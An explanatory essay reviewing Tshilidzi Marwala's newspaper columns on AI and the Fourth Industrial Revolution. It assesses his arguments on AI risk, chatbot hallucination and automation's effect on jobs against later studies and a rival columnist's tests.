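# Tshilidzi Marwala's newspaper columns on technology and AI in the South African press

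## Who Marwala is and where the columns appeared

Tshilidzi Marwala is a South African engineer who works on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 1 March 2023 he has been Rector of the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching body, and for the five years before that he ran the University of Johannesburg. Alongside these jobs he has written about two hundred opinion columns for South African newspapers and news sites, most of them since 2018. In many of them he explains to general readers what AI is, how it will affect their work and what the country should do about it.

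Marwala comes from Duthuni, a village in Limpopo province. In the United Nations' *Use AI responsibly for a better world*, a podcast interview, he traces his first lessons in engineering to his grandmother's handmade clay pots. His CV, which The World Academy of Sciences hosts as TWAS's *Tshilidzi Marwala Curriculum Vitae*, covers his education and career. After a degree in mechanical engineering in Ohio, he took a doctorate at Cambridge, submitting his thesis in 2000. It used neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise patterns from examples instead of following written rules, to find faults from vibration data. Damage changes the way a structure vibrates, so an engineer can train a network on recordings from damaged and undamaged structures until it can detect a fault from the vibrations alone. At South African Breweries, from 2001 to 2003, he built an artificial beer taster.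 He then became a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand, moved to the University of Johannesburg as dean of engineering in 2009, and became its vice-chancellor (the head of the university) in January 2018.

Marwala worked on AI in engineering long before most newspaper readers had heard of it. The research interests on his CV include missing data, decision science, economics and the computer modelling of structures, which are quite different from the chatbots he has written about since 2023. He sometimes draws on his earlier work in the columns. In Business Day's *Africa must reap the benefits of its own data* (2019), he recalls that as a doctoral student he had to create every algorithm he needed, whereas Google now gives such algorithms away. He concludes that the advantage has passed to whoever holds the data.

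### The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Commission

The columns often use the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", usually shortened to 4IR. It is Klaus Schwab's name for a supposed new industrial age in which AI, robotics, biotechnology and related technologies merge physical, digital and biological systems. Schwab founded the World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly meetings at Davos. In his scheme, steam drove the first revolution, electricity and mass production the second, and computers the third. Calling the present changes a fourth revolution implies that they are a break with the computer age rather than a continuation of it. Marwala accepts this, though not everyone does. He gave a public lecture on the 4IR in Johannesburg in 2016, and Schwab later wrote the foreword to a book on the subject that Marwala co-edited.

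The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" (4IR) became more prominent in South African politics in 2018. Cyril Ramaphosa became president that February and promised a commission on the digital industrial revolution in his first State of the Nation address. Marwala's list of talks for the same year includes a roundtable in Parliament on the opportunities and threats of the 4IR. The idea probably appealed partly because the country had slow growth and very high unemployment, and it gave a new government a way to talk about catching up.

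The advisory Presidential Commission on the 4IR followed, with Ramaphosa as chair and Marwala as his deputy. In 2020 it made eight recommendations, which Marwala explained one at a time in the weekly *Mail & Guardian*. From 2019, therefore, Marwala was helping to shape the policy he wrote about in his 4IR columns. Editors were open about this, and the note under the *Business Day* column gives both his university post and his place on the Commission.

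The 4IR was also the university's official programme. Marwala's CV says his task there was to position the institution "to drive the fourth industrial revolution (4IR) in South Africa", and under him it made an introductory AI course compulsory for all undergraduates. In his columns between 2018 and 2020, he applied the phrase to subjects as varied as mining, sport, libraries and the church.

### The columns by outlet and date

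Marwala's CV has the fullest list of his press writing, up to July 2022. He counts 241 newspaper articles, which matches the list's 245 numbered lines minus four that contain only a web address. But some of the 241 are not newspaper articles. They include letters to *Time* and *The Economist*, 23 pieces for the business magazine *Forbes Africa*, nine for *Umrabulo* (a journal of the African National Congress) and a scientific preprint on Covid-19 that is listed twice. Without the letters, magazine pieces, preprint and repeats, about 170 columns in newspapers and on news sites remain.

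The table gives the main outlets on that list. Voices 360 was an opinion site of Independent Media, the group that publishes the *Sunday Independent*.

| Outlet | When | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| *City Press* | 2005–2007, then September 2018 to June 2020 | 4, then 6 |
| *Sunday Independent* | March to December 2018 | 14, with about a dozen more by May 2020 |
| *Daily Maverick* | September 2018 to July 2022 | about 70 |
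| *Business Day* | October 2018, May 2019, September 2021 | 3, one of them first in *Daily Maverick* |
| *Sunday Times* | December 2018 to October 2020 | 6 |
| Voices 360 | February 2019 to January 2021 | more than 30 |
| *Mail & Guardian* | 2015, then 2019 to 2021 | 16, including the eight on the Commission |

His first newspaper column on the list, published in *City Press* on 24 April 2005, was about training leaders. The next few were about power cuts and telephone lines. The earliest column found so far on AI and the 4IR appeared in *The New Age*, a daily that has since closed, on 27 December 2017, five days before he took charge of the university. The CV lists only "selected" articles, and includes neither this column nor any from *Business Report*, the business pages of the Independent papers.

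In 2018 Marwala wrote mainly for the *Sunday Independent*, with a column every two or three weeks. The news site *Daily Maverick* then became his main platform. It publishes outside writers under the label Opinionista, with a notice that the views are the writer's own, as on *Embracing AI's transformative potential as a path to inclusive growth* (2024). In his earliest column there, in September 2018, Marwala asked whether accountants or engineers should run a modern bank. The university's copy, *The banking industry is becoming a digital rather than a physical system* (2018), opens with his recent visits to the boards of Barclays Africa and the insurer Discovery to talk about the 4IR.

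Marwala's output peaked in 2020. Including magazine pieces, his CV lists about 20 items for 2018, about 30 for 2019, more than 90 for 2020 and a little under 30 for 2021. In 2020 he published close to two a week while running a university of 50,000 students through the pandemic. He drew much of his material from Covid-19 and the Commission's recommendations.

Many of the columns have little or nothing to do with AI. Marwala wrote about Eskom, the state electricity company whose failures cause the country's power cuts, and about tribalism, xenophobia and the riots of July 2021. He wrote repeatedly about leadership, often by discussing a dead statesman or an African novel.

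### From 2023: fewer solo columns

Marwala kept writing columns after he moved to the United Nations University. *The Perils of Acting Too Slowly in Embracing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) appeared in *Daily Maverick* that November, and the university republished it. *Daily Maverick*'s page of pieces tagged with his name lists 17 later columns, dated from 14 February 2024 to 13 October 2025. He wrote nine alone, seven with Letlhokwa George Mpedi, a labour lawyer who succeeded him at the University of Johannesburg, and one with Busani Ngcaweni.

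Marwala wrote the first seven of the 17 columns alone, but eight of the ten from December 2024 onwards have a second author. Six of the seven he wrote with Mpedi, nearly all on labour law and work, came out within eight weeks at the start of 2025. In the years to July 2022, he shared the byline on only seven of about 70 *Daily Maverick* columns. Mpedi's field is the law discussed in the recent columns on work, so it would be a mistake to read them as Marwala's views alone.

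The *Mail & Guardian*'s *Artificial Intelligence* page also includes a joint article by Marwala and Mpedi on digital child labour, from 20 May 2025. The latest newspaper column on the *Daily Maverick* page, from 13 October 2025, is about whether generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) is "just a mirage of truth". Marwala and Mpedi's *From 3,375 Proverbs To 100 New Ones* (2026), an article on AI and African proverbs, appeared later in *Forbes Africa*.

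### How far to trust the record

None of these lists is complete. The Daily Maverick page lacks the November 2023 column and everything before it. The Mail & Guardian's author page for Marwala has 15 pieces, including the whole series on the Commission, but not the 2015 and 2019 articles that he lists himself. No list covers the period between July 2022, when the CV ends, and February 2024, when the tag page starts; there are only single columns. The gap is unfortunate because it includes the release of ChatGPT.

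Adding up titles would also count some columns more than once, because Independent Media often ran the same text in several of its papers under different headlines. A column on libraries appeared in five of them in November 2019. Sometimes a rival group published the same text too. The *Business Day* column on African data begins almost word for word like Marwala's *Leveraging on our data heritage* (2019), which Voices 360 had published one day earlier.

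The University of Johannesburg's press database does not help trace Marwala's columns. Under his name, it lists *The VBS autopsy* (University of Johannesburg, 2026), with seven entries for media coverage. The article, by Pali Lehohla (2026), is about the scandal at VBS, a failed South African bank, and mentions a long telephone call between Lehohla and Marwala.

Some of the originals, including the *Business Day* column, are behind paywalls, so readers without a subscription have to rely on the copies on the two universities' websites. The universities chose which columns to copy and sometimes gave them new headlines. Dates can differ too. Marwala's *Help is close at hand in the fight against corruption* (2020), a *Sunday Times* column, is dated 16 August in the Johannesburg copy but 14 August in his CV. The 14th was a Friday, so the university is probably right. The two-day difference doesn't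 affect an argument about what Marwala thought in 2020, but a quotation taken from a copy may not match the newspaper's exact wording.

Some columns began as speeches. On 6 December 2023, Marwala gave the Mapungubwe Annual Lecture for a South African research institute. *Daily Maverick* published an edited version, which the United Nations University reposted as Marwala's *Resistance Is Futile* (2023). News24 ran the full speech under a milder title about a country at the crossroads, and in that version Marwala (2023) warns of the same danger, that South Africa will fail to keep pace with AI. The two versions should therefore count as one statement of his position. He also had help with at least one piece that carries only his name. At the end of a *Forbes Africa* article on data sovereignty, Marwala thanks two people "for their preparatory work".

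The last difficulty is that Marwala's position gave him reasons beyond the evidence to present the 4IR as real, near and urgent. The news site Inside Education ran a column of his on banking with a note that he "writes in his personal capacity", but his CV lists his newspaper articles "around the theme of the 4IR" with his work as vice-chancellor, alongside new campuses and fundraising. By his own account, the columns were part of his job, which was to make Johannesburg the university of the 4IR. That does not make his arguments wrong, and he had been lecturing on the subject before he got the post. He also had interests outside the university. In 2019 he joined the board of Nedbank, one of South Africa's large banks, and that December *Daily Maverick* ran his column on how AI was changing banking.

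## How the columns explain AI and how far readers should trust it

Many of Marwala's explanatory columns follow a similar pattern. He starts with a story or a book, gives a short definition, adds an analogy and some South African examples, and ends with advice. Readers need no technical background to follow him, though some columns contain very little technical explanation.

*Can AI make us more rational?*, a column for *City Press*, begins with a killing in the part of Limpopo where Marwala grew up. A couple quarrelled one morning, and later that day lightning struck their compound and killed the wife. A few days afterwards their son hacked his father to death, accusing him of making the lightning. Marwala, who was ten, says he knew the family and has changed the names. He uses the story to define superstition as a false causal link to some hidden force, and contrasts it with rational thinking,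 "the use of information and logic to arrive efficiently at a conclusion". He then discusses foot-binding in China and a South African health insurer's tracking app. He ends with five pieces of advice, including investing in AI in schools and teaching scientific thinking from preschool onwards.

The argument is weakest where it moves from superstition to AI. Marwala states that AI machines are more rational than people and cites "our research" without saying what he measured. He adds that hospitals, banks and armed forces use AI for this reason, but organisations also adopt tools because they are cheap or fast. One of his examples, a combat drone that maximises enemy casualties, is rational only in the sense that it pursues its goal efficiently.

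The university's copy of the column has no date, but the column probably belongs to his *City Press* run of 2018 to 2020. Marwala was far more cautious in a research paper that The Next Web (2018) quoted that December. He argued there that AI models fit the data without being physically realistic, so they are wrong even when they are useful, and a decision based on a wrong model "cannot possibly be rational". The two positions may be compatible, since he grants in the column that machines have only limited rationality. But he ranks machines above people in the column without including the paper's objection.

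The stories in the columns also need checking. In a column against believing things without evidence, Marwala recalls hearing in Cambridge that the yearly bonfire near his house began as a burning of witches. This is probably false, because English courts generally hanged people convicted of witchcraft.

Marwala wrote *Artificial Intelligence: An inhumane future?* for *Daily Maverick* in the week he spoke at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. Oxford Union (2019) posted a video of the event on 18 February 2019. The column opens with the "best of times" passage from Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and defines AI as "the art of making machines think at the least like human beings". Marwala pairs good uses of AI with bad ones. He has built a system that predicts whether two countries will fight, from facts such as the distance between their capitals and the trade between them, but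 armies are putting AI into weapons that can fire without human consent. His university's systems detect epilepsy better than doctors do, but medical AI learns from patients in affluent areas and works less well in poor ones. He closes by calling for more democratic control of technology and data.

The pairs are easy to remember and avoid both hype and panic, but they do not show how big each benefit or harm is. The medical pair is the most useful because Marwala gives the cause of the problem, so readers can work out the remedy. The firefighting example is much weaker because he writes that three firefighters who died in Johannesburg the year before would have lived if robots had fought the fire, but names no robot that could have fought it.

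### Danger: GPT-3, gods and Frankenstein

In September 2020 Marwala responded to an opinion piece in *The Guardian* written by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The newspaper's editors had asked it for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. In *Artificial intelligence and the end of history* (2020), published under his name in Business Report, Marwala was not persuaded. He found the piece biased and said it "reeked of pomposity and self-indulgence".

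He also told his readers that GPT-3 works by completing a prompt, and printed the prompt. The prompt is enough to explain the bias, because the editors had asked for one side of the argument. Marwala doesn't point this out, and later he quotes GPT-3 on the value of reason as if it were another commentator. Most of the column is about the 4IR. It ends with a line about the Industrial Revolution that he credits to a philosopher speaking "in the fifteenth century", about three hundred years before the Industrial Revolution began.

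Two months later, on 26 November, *Daily Maverick* ran his fullest discussion of whether AI could destroy humanity. Marwala (2020), in *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution deliver us unto the gods*, starts from Yuval Harari's book *Homo Deus* and gives two reasons for calm. First, existing machines are narrow, meaning that each does one kind of task well. AlphaGo, which beat a human champion at the board game Go, cannot drive or make coffee. Second, a machine would need consciousness to intend harm, and nobody has shown that machines are conscious. He concludes that the existential threat is "minimal" until machines become generally intelligent.

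The sentence that the threat is "still real" appears only in the summary above the article, which an editor may have written. Even so, it is more cautious than *Rational machines are no threat to humanity, says UJ’s Prof Marwala*, the headline of the University of Johannesburg's report on a 2018 public dialogue.

Both reasons now look weak. The argument from narrowness depended on machines staying narrow, but a single chatbot can now write software, answer medical questions and search the web. The argument from consciousness was doubtful from the start, because a machine can do great harm without intending anything. An autonomous weapon, for example, can pick the wrong target and kill someone without being conscious. Marwala himself had raised a similar case in the Oxford Union column.

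The rest of the column is more reliable. Marwala warns about fake video made with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations until a second can no longer detect them. He also explains why banks' credit-scoring programs discriminate against the poor and why face recognition works worse for people of African descent, whose faces appear less often in the data. He asks for standards on balanced data and fairness testing, and for algorithms whose decisions can be explained.

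### Error: the columns of 2024

By 2024 Marwala was writing more about the errors machines make and less about whether they might turn against people. That year Daily Maverick ran three columns by him about error, on 23 February, 17 July and 26 September.

The February column, United Nations University's *Risks of AI Prediction Performance Should Be Measured*, opens at Elim Hospital in Limpopo. No doctor is in sight, so a nurse runs a patient's lung x-ray through an AI system, which finds no pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). Marwala, who built a system for this diagnosis with two colleagues in 2007, wants the AI's result to include a confidence level, for instance 80%. He wants the law to require this for critical uses such as healthcare.

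Marwala bases the method on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, but doesn't show how it yields a figure like 80%. An ordinary neural network learns one set of internal numbers and gives one answer. In the Bayesian version, engineers keep many plausible sets and give more weight to those that fit the data better. If the sets that find no embolism carry 80% of the weight, the system reports 80% confidence. Running many versions of a network takes more computing power than running one, a drawback that Marwala mentions and has worked on reducing.

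A stated confidence helps the nurse only if it is accurate, meaning that about 80 of every 100 diagnoses marked "80%" are right. A system trained on patients in rich hospitals could get its percentages wrong at Elim for the same reason Marwala gave in 2019 for why its diagnoses could be wrong. He doesn't ask for the system to be tested on local patients, though that would probably matter as much as the percentage itself.

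In July he argued that accuracy is not truth. The column, which the United Nations University republished, blames the mean square error, a common way to score predictions. One takes the gap between each prediction and the actual value, squares it, and averages the results:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (actual value − predicted value)²

If a program forecasts 20°C and 22°C and the thermometer then shows 21°C and 22°C, its average error is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5°C. Marwala says such a measure suits quantities that vary smoothly, whereas a statement such as "Marwala was born in Duthuni" is either true or false.

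This explanation is wrong for chatbots. Developers train them mainly by penalising a model when it gives a low probability to the word that actually came next in a text, a measure designed for choices between separate options. Marwala's warning still holds, because this kind of training also rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true.

He illustrated the point with a test. He asked Google's Gemini "Who is Tshianeo Marwala?", which was his grandmother's name, and it described a former vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg who works on AI, which fits Marwala himself. His explanation, that the internet holds far more about him than about her, is plausible. The answer was wrong, so it is an odd example of something accurate but untrue. But he named the product and printed the question and the reply, so anyone could repeat the test.

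The September column, United Nations University's *AI is Not a High-Precision Technology*, presents the argument of his 2018 paper to newspaper readers. Marwala quotes the statistician George Box, "all models are wrong, but some are useful", and contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where small deviations can be catastrophic. He adds that an AI which is too precise is flawed because it has memorised its examples instead of learning from them, which engineers call overfitting. He leaves out that such precision is a fault only when it disappears on new cases. His practical worry is that employers who think AI is infallible will rely on it too much and let it make decisions, and that when one goes wrong, it will be unclear whether the developer, the employer or the worker is responsible.

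### The librarian, the storyteller and the Venda test

Marwala applied these ideas to chatbots in a *Daily Maverick* column on 13 October 2025, which United Nations University also published as *Is Generative AI a New Frontier in Digital Interaction*. The column's central analogy compares a search engine to a librarian, who finds documents and leaves the reader to judge them, and generative AI to a storyteller, who aims to tell a coherent story.

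A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text so far. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. No step checks whether the answer is true, though true sentences are often likely ones.

Marwala then reports what he calls the "Venda identity test". The Venda are a people of northern Limpopo, and he is one of them. He stresses that he despises tribalism and chose the subject because he knows it well. He asked "a well-known generative AI" to identify famous Venda people. It placed him correctly but made three errors:

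- It described President Cyril Ramaphosa as a speaker of the language who is not Venda. He is Venda, and Marwala suspects that the model went by his birthplace, Soweto.
- It listed the theologian Tinyiko Maluleke, who is Tsonga, as Venda. Maluleke has ties to Valdezia, a Tsonga settlement near Venda territory, and Marwala admits that many South Africans might make the same mistake.
- It called Frank Chikane, a church leader and anti-apartheid activist, Venda, which he is not. Marwala calls this a pure hallucination, possibly prompted by Chikane's activism at a university near the region.

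These explanations are guesses, and he marks them as such with "probably" and "possibly". He could not see the model's inner workings, and three errors from one conversation are too few to establish a pattern.

He derives four dangers from the test. A chatbot doesn't show where its answer came from, so the reader cannot trace it. Its fluent prose makes falsehoods sound authoritative. Its knowledge stops when its training ended, which he calls the "time capsule gap". And when it is wrong, it is unclear who is to blame. As a remedy, he proposes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first looks up documents and then bases its answer on them, with citations. Until such systems "become commonplace", he says, users should treat every answer as a starting point for checking.

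### Van Spaandonk's reply

Eleven days later RJ van Spaandonk, who works with generative AI professionally, replied in Daily Maverick with *Moving beyond misconceptions to embrace a new frontier*. He objected that Marwala had not named the model, quoted his prompt or said how many people the chatbot had listed. Three errors would be poor in a list of ten names, he argued, but impressive in a list of a thousand. He added that leading chatbots could already search the internet, so the claim about a time capsule gap was "simply no longer true".

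These criticisms are fair. Marwala reported his 2024 test of Gemini properly, but he gave less detail about his 2025 test, even though more of his argument depended on it. He was also out of date on search. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, a summary of an audit by the ratings company NewsGuard, reports that chatbots were drawing on the live internet for current events by August 2025. Ordinary users therefore already had the remedy that Marwala presented as a future advance.

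Van Spaandonk then ran a different test from Marwala's. He used GPT-5 Pro with web access, which cost R4,000 a month for near-unlimited use. He first asked for a method of determining a South African's tribal identity, instead of asking for famous Venda people, and the model declined to provide a method. He then asked it about the three names. It identified Maluleke as Tsonga because Maluleke has said so himself. It suggested that Ramaphosa is Venda but would not confirm it, and it would not label Chikane.

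The model thus gave one firm answer out of three. Van Spaandonk calls the refusals nuanced, and a model that declines to guess avoids the fault Marwala complained of. But refusals are weak evidence of how often the model would be wrong if it answered. Van Spaandonk's prompt also stated that tribal identity does not depend on where a person was born or lives, which warned the model against the confusions Marwala had diagnosed. And Marwala's column, which contained the correct answers, had been online for days. Van Spaandonk did not tell the model to avoid looking it up until he pressed it again about Chikane, and he relied on the model's own statement that it had not looked.

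Van Spaandonk linked to his ChatGPT conversation, so readers could inspect his evidence, which they could not do with Marwala's. He says three other models gave comparable results, including one he calls "Claude Sonnet 4.1", though Anthropic had released no model by that name. Duncan Greaves joked in the comments that AI would be reliable for those able to spend R4,000 a month: "For everyone else, sorry for you." Greaves has a point, because Marwala was writing for the general public, while van Spaandonk tested a product that he himself says most people cannot afford.

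### What chatbots with search still get wrong

Van Spaandonk then blamed hallucinations mostly on bad prompting and treated web search as having solved the problem of outdated knowledge. Evidence from that autumn already suggested that this view was too simple. In the NewsGuard audit, chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. A study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, announced in the same month as the exchange (EBU, 2025), found a significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers and major inaccuracies in 20%.

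The most detailed test from 2026, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues), asked models hard questions on law, medicine, research papers and coding. It told them to cite a source for each factual claim, then used another AI to open the sources and check them. For coding, it checked whether the software the models named exists. Web search cut the average hallucination rate across the four subjects from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. Every prompt asked for evidence, so careless prompting is unlikely to explain the remaining hallucinations.

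The results for research questions separate two kinds of failure:

| Model | Web search | Faulty reference | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search on, the models seldom invented sources, but they often cited real sources for claims those sources do not support. Retrieval-augmented generation therefore helps a great deal, but it does not do everything Marwala hoped it would. The questions were deliberately difficult, and newer models have come out since. Fan and colleagues note that an earlier GPT-5 model with search correctly answered about 95% of short questions with a single answer.

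They also ran a smaller experiment relevant to both of Marwala's tests, asking models about artworks and papers that do not exist and about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline the invented items and guess at the obscure ones, perhaps because a few traces in the training data prompt a guess. Marwala's grandmother and the ancestry of a South African theologian are the sort of obscure subjects that models would guess at. His choice of test was therefore better than van Spaandonk allowed, although he reported it badly.

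On news, chatbots' accuracy varies with the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more encouraging. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search engines did.

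That last result is a problem for the librarian analogy, since a librarian can hand over a shelf of propaganda. It does not extend to the AI summaries above search results, which did worse than the links. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's summaries.

Marwala's advice has stayed much the same. In a United Nations podcast published on 28 July 2026, he says "I would not trust AI" and tells listeners to "use it, always doubt it, always verify what it tells you". The evidence supports him, provided that verifying means reading the source and not just confirming that it exists. This is slow work, and two postgraduates took around ten hours when Fan and colleagues had them check just over 120 claims in ten chatbot answers about research papers.

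## What the columns say about jobs

Marwala made his starkest forecast about work in *The fourth industrial revolution and the prospect of human irrelevance*, which the *Sunday Times* published on 23 December 2018. He wrote that the first three industrial revolutions created huge numbers of jobs, but that the fourth "will make human beings irrelevant".

He bases this on a rule he calls "Moravec's dilemma" (usually known as Moravec's paradox), after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In Marwala's version, the longer humans have been doing something, on an evolutionary timescale, the harder it is to automate. He argues that kindness is extremely hard to automate because people have practised it for tens of thousands of years, and that writing is easier because it is only about 6,000 years old. He says companies no longer employ people to check spelling and grammar because Microsoft Word does it.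 He concludes that intelligent machines will affect white-collar workers more than blue-collar ones, presumably because office work relies on recent skills. He challenges anyone who doubts this to find a robot that can prune a garden tree.

AI systems built at Marwala's university detect epilepsy, monitor dams and score loan applicants, tasks that doctors, engineers and bankers used to do. As machines take over more jobs, he expects less work and more inequality, which will reduce total spending and depress the markets. Workers once formed trade unions to fight exploitation, but he sees irrelevance as a new problem, which will also damage people's sense of who they are.

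Marwala proposes three remedies:

- laws that regulate the new technologies, protect citizens' ownership of data and tax platform companies such as Uber and Facebook
- incentives to collect and own local data, for want of which Google Maps mispronounces indigenous street names
- a broader education that mixes technical and social subjects and teaches critical thinking, because the remaining jobs will need empathy

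These remedies don't fit the forecast. If enough jobs will need empathy to justify training people for them, people are not irrelevant. None of the three remedies replaces the lost wages either. A tax on platforms could raise the money to do so, but Marwala doesn't say how the government should spend it.

### What Moravec's rule can support

Moravec's own observation, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, was narrower. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He thought this was because the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience, whereas abstract thought is a "new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

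The kindness example fails on that timescale, because Moravec gave abstract thought roughly the same age, tens of thousands of years, and considered it easy to automate. Marwala could have argued instead that kindness depends on much older abilities, such as reading faces and caring for the young. But then the result of applying the rule depends on which abilities one counts.

Driving raises the same difficulty. In another column, Marwala says it is easier to automate than kindness because it is "a relatively new skill". It is also far newer than writing, so by his rule it should have been automated first. But chatbots were writing fluent prose for millions of people while driverless cars were still rare, despite more than a decade of tests on public roads. Although driving is new, it relies on seeing and moving, which are very old skills.

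In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it predicts nothing. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as football, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. Leaving those out makes the remaining tasks look like a paradox. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of a skill that is hard for machines until a deep learning breakthrough around 2012. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so the gardener's job may be less safe than Marwala suggests.

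Erdil (2024) uses the paradox more in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, but he too says that a task's difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI.

Even a reliable rule would apply only to tasks, and most jobs involve several. Publishers still employ editors although Word checks spelling. Whether a job survives depends on how much of it the machine can do and on how much more of the service people want once it takes less labour. Suppose ten radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans, and AI halves the time each scan takes. Each patient now needs 20% less of the radiologists' time, so eight could treat the same number of patients. But if the hospital treats 25% more patients, it still needs all ten. Marwala doesn't consider this possibility in the *Sunday Times*.

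### Milder forecasts, before and after

Six months earlier, Marwala (2018) had described a limit to automation in *Will artificial intelligence affect our living standards*, a *Sunday Independent* column of 24 June. He declares a "post-work era", as he had in *The New Age* the previous December, and cites a World Economic Forum forecast that 70% of today's jobs will be gone in 30 years. He then adapts a model from Arthur Lewis, a Nobel laureate in economics from St Lucia. Lewis argued that a poor country can develop by moving workers from farms to factories and reinvesting the profits, until moving more workers is no longer profitable. Marwala replaces the farms with a human economy and the factories with a machine economy. In his version, work moves to the machines until a machine costs more than a person, perhaps because the task is too complicated or because patients prefer a human doctor.

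This contradicts the December forecast, since people remain useful wherever they are cheaper or preferred. But it is less comforting than it looks, because the limit shifts as machines get cheaper. The analogy is also imperfect, because Lewis's farm workers move with the work and earn wages in the factory, while in Marwala's version only the work moves.

The same column has his clearest example of how automation could reduce the state's tax revenue. If 100 workers at a car plant in Tshwane each pay R5,000 a month in tax and the plant automates their jobs, the revenue service loses R500,000 a month. Marwala says it can avoid the loss only by raising the company's tax by the same amount, which amounts to taxing robots. He overlooks that a company that saves on wages will probably make more profit, and that it already pays tax on profit. He ends by saying the 4IR "should not lead to a drop in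 the standard of living". This reads more as a goal than a forecast, because he makes it depend on balancing labour, automation and taxation.

Marwala wrote the column that mentions driving, *UJ experts explore AI and the future of work*, with Yu Ke, an education researcher at the University of Johannesburg. It was first published in *Daily Maverick*. They expect long-term jobs to disappear and people to share the remaining work, with two half-time teachers replacing one full-time teacher. This is a milder outcome than irrelevance, but the two teachers would still share one salary. Marwala and Ke mention a universal basic income and a robot tax, but spend most of the column on identity and the value of unpaid work, such as caring for the sick. They also use Moravec's paradox, but conclude that AI will affect both blue-collar and white-collar jobs, without saying which they expect it to affect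 more.

By 2020 Marwala was telling readers not to be afraid. In *Let's not fear artificial intelligence, let's embrace it*, published on 18 February, Marwala (2020) still predicts "massive job losses" and mentions the thousands of jobs that South African banks had cut. His forecast is much the same as before, but he recommends a different attitude. He argues that if people had given in to fear during the earlier industrial revolutions, "we would still be trapped in the dark ages". In 2018, however, he had said that the fourth revolution differs from the other three in its effect on jobs. If so, the earlier revolutions are no reason for confidence about this one. His forecasts also did not become steadily milder. In November 2020 he wrote that automation "will decimate the labour market".

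The clearest break with 2018 came on 21 June 2022, when Marwala (2022) wrote in *Reimagine the future of medicine and education in the 21st century* that "AI will not replace radiologists" and compared AI to magnetic resonance imaging, another useful tool. He cites studies in which AI matched or beat doctors at reading scans, but argues that it takes over the tedious parts of the job and leaves doctors time for more patients. This distinction between tasks and jobs was missing in 2018. Later evidence supports him on radiology. An article quoted in *Dr Bot*, a discussion on the HIFA health forum, says that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis, that AI models do worse in hospitals than in tests, and that regulators and insurers are reluctant to let them work alone.

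The two positions are compatible only if the 2018 forecast is weakened. South Africa's public hospitals are short of doctors, so doctors will quickly fill any time that AI saves by seeing more patients. A bank that automates its counters may have no extra customers to serve. Some professions could therefore keep their jobs while the total amount of work shrinks, but humans would still be far from irrelevant. Marwala was also writing about his university's plan for a medical school, which would have been hard to justify if doctors were about to become obsolete.

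### What has happened to office jobs

Early on, Marwala correctly identified which jobs AI could affect most. Researchers measure this as "exposure" by comparing the tasks in each occupation with what AI can do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares several such measures. Frey and Osborne's 2017 measure ranked office support, installation and repair work highest. Newer measures give the highest scores to more skilled fields such as business, computing and teaching. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that exposure in Britain rises with skill, the opposite of the pattern in earlier waves of automation. The consultancy PwC found a similar pattern in South Africa, with managers, teachers and business professionals among the most exposed and cleaners, labourers and building workers among the least.

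But AI may help an exposed worker instead of taking their job, and the employment figures are much less clear. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* sorts South African job advertisements into four groups by exposure to AI. Advertisements in all four groups peaked in 2023 and then fell. By 2025, the most and least exposed groups each had about 70% as many advertisements as in 2021. PwC blames the weak economy and sees no clear link with AI. In the last year, however, advertisements fell by about 40% in the most exposed group and by 30–35% in the others. This difference is weak evidence for Marwala's forecast, since advertisements measure hiring and not the number of people in work.

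Such findings can also change quickly. A year earlier PwC had reported that vacancies for the more exposed jobs grew by 32% between 2021 and 2024, against 14% for the less exposed, according to Consultancy.co.za's *Social inequality will curb most of South Africa's potential productivity gains* (2025).

Australia has better data, because its government counted jobs. DEWR, the employment department, found no broad upheaval, but between November 2022 and February 2026 employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. This fits Marwala's claim that white-collar work would suffer more, although the most exposed occupations were still adding jobs.

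Lack of AI use is unlikely to explain the small effect in South Africa. In an early 2026 survey by the Bureau for Economic Research, 95% of managers and professionals said they used AI in their working week, 41% of them for more than five hours. *AI drives rise of hybrid entry-level roles in SA* (Malinga, 2026) reports a study by the youth employment group Harambee, which found that AI was changing entry-level jobs rather than eliminating them.

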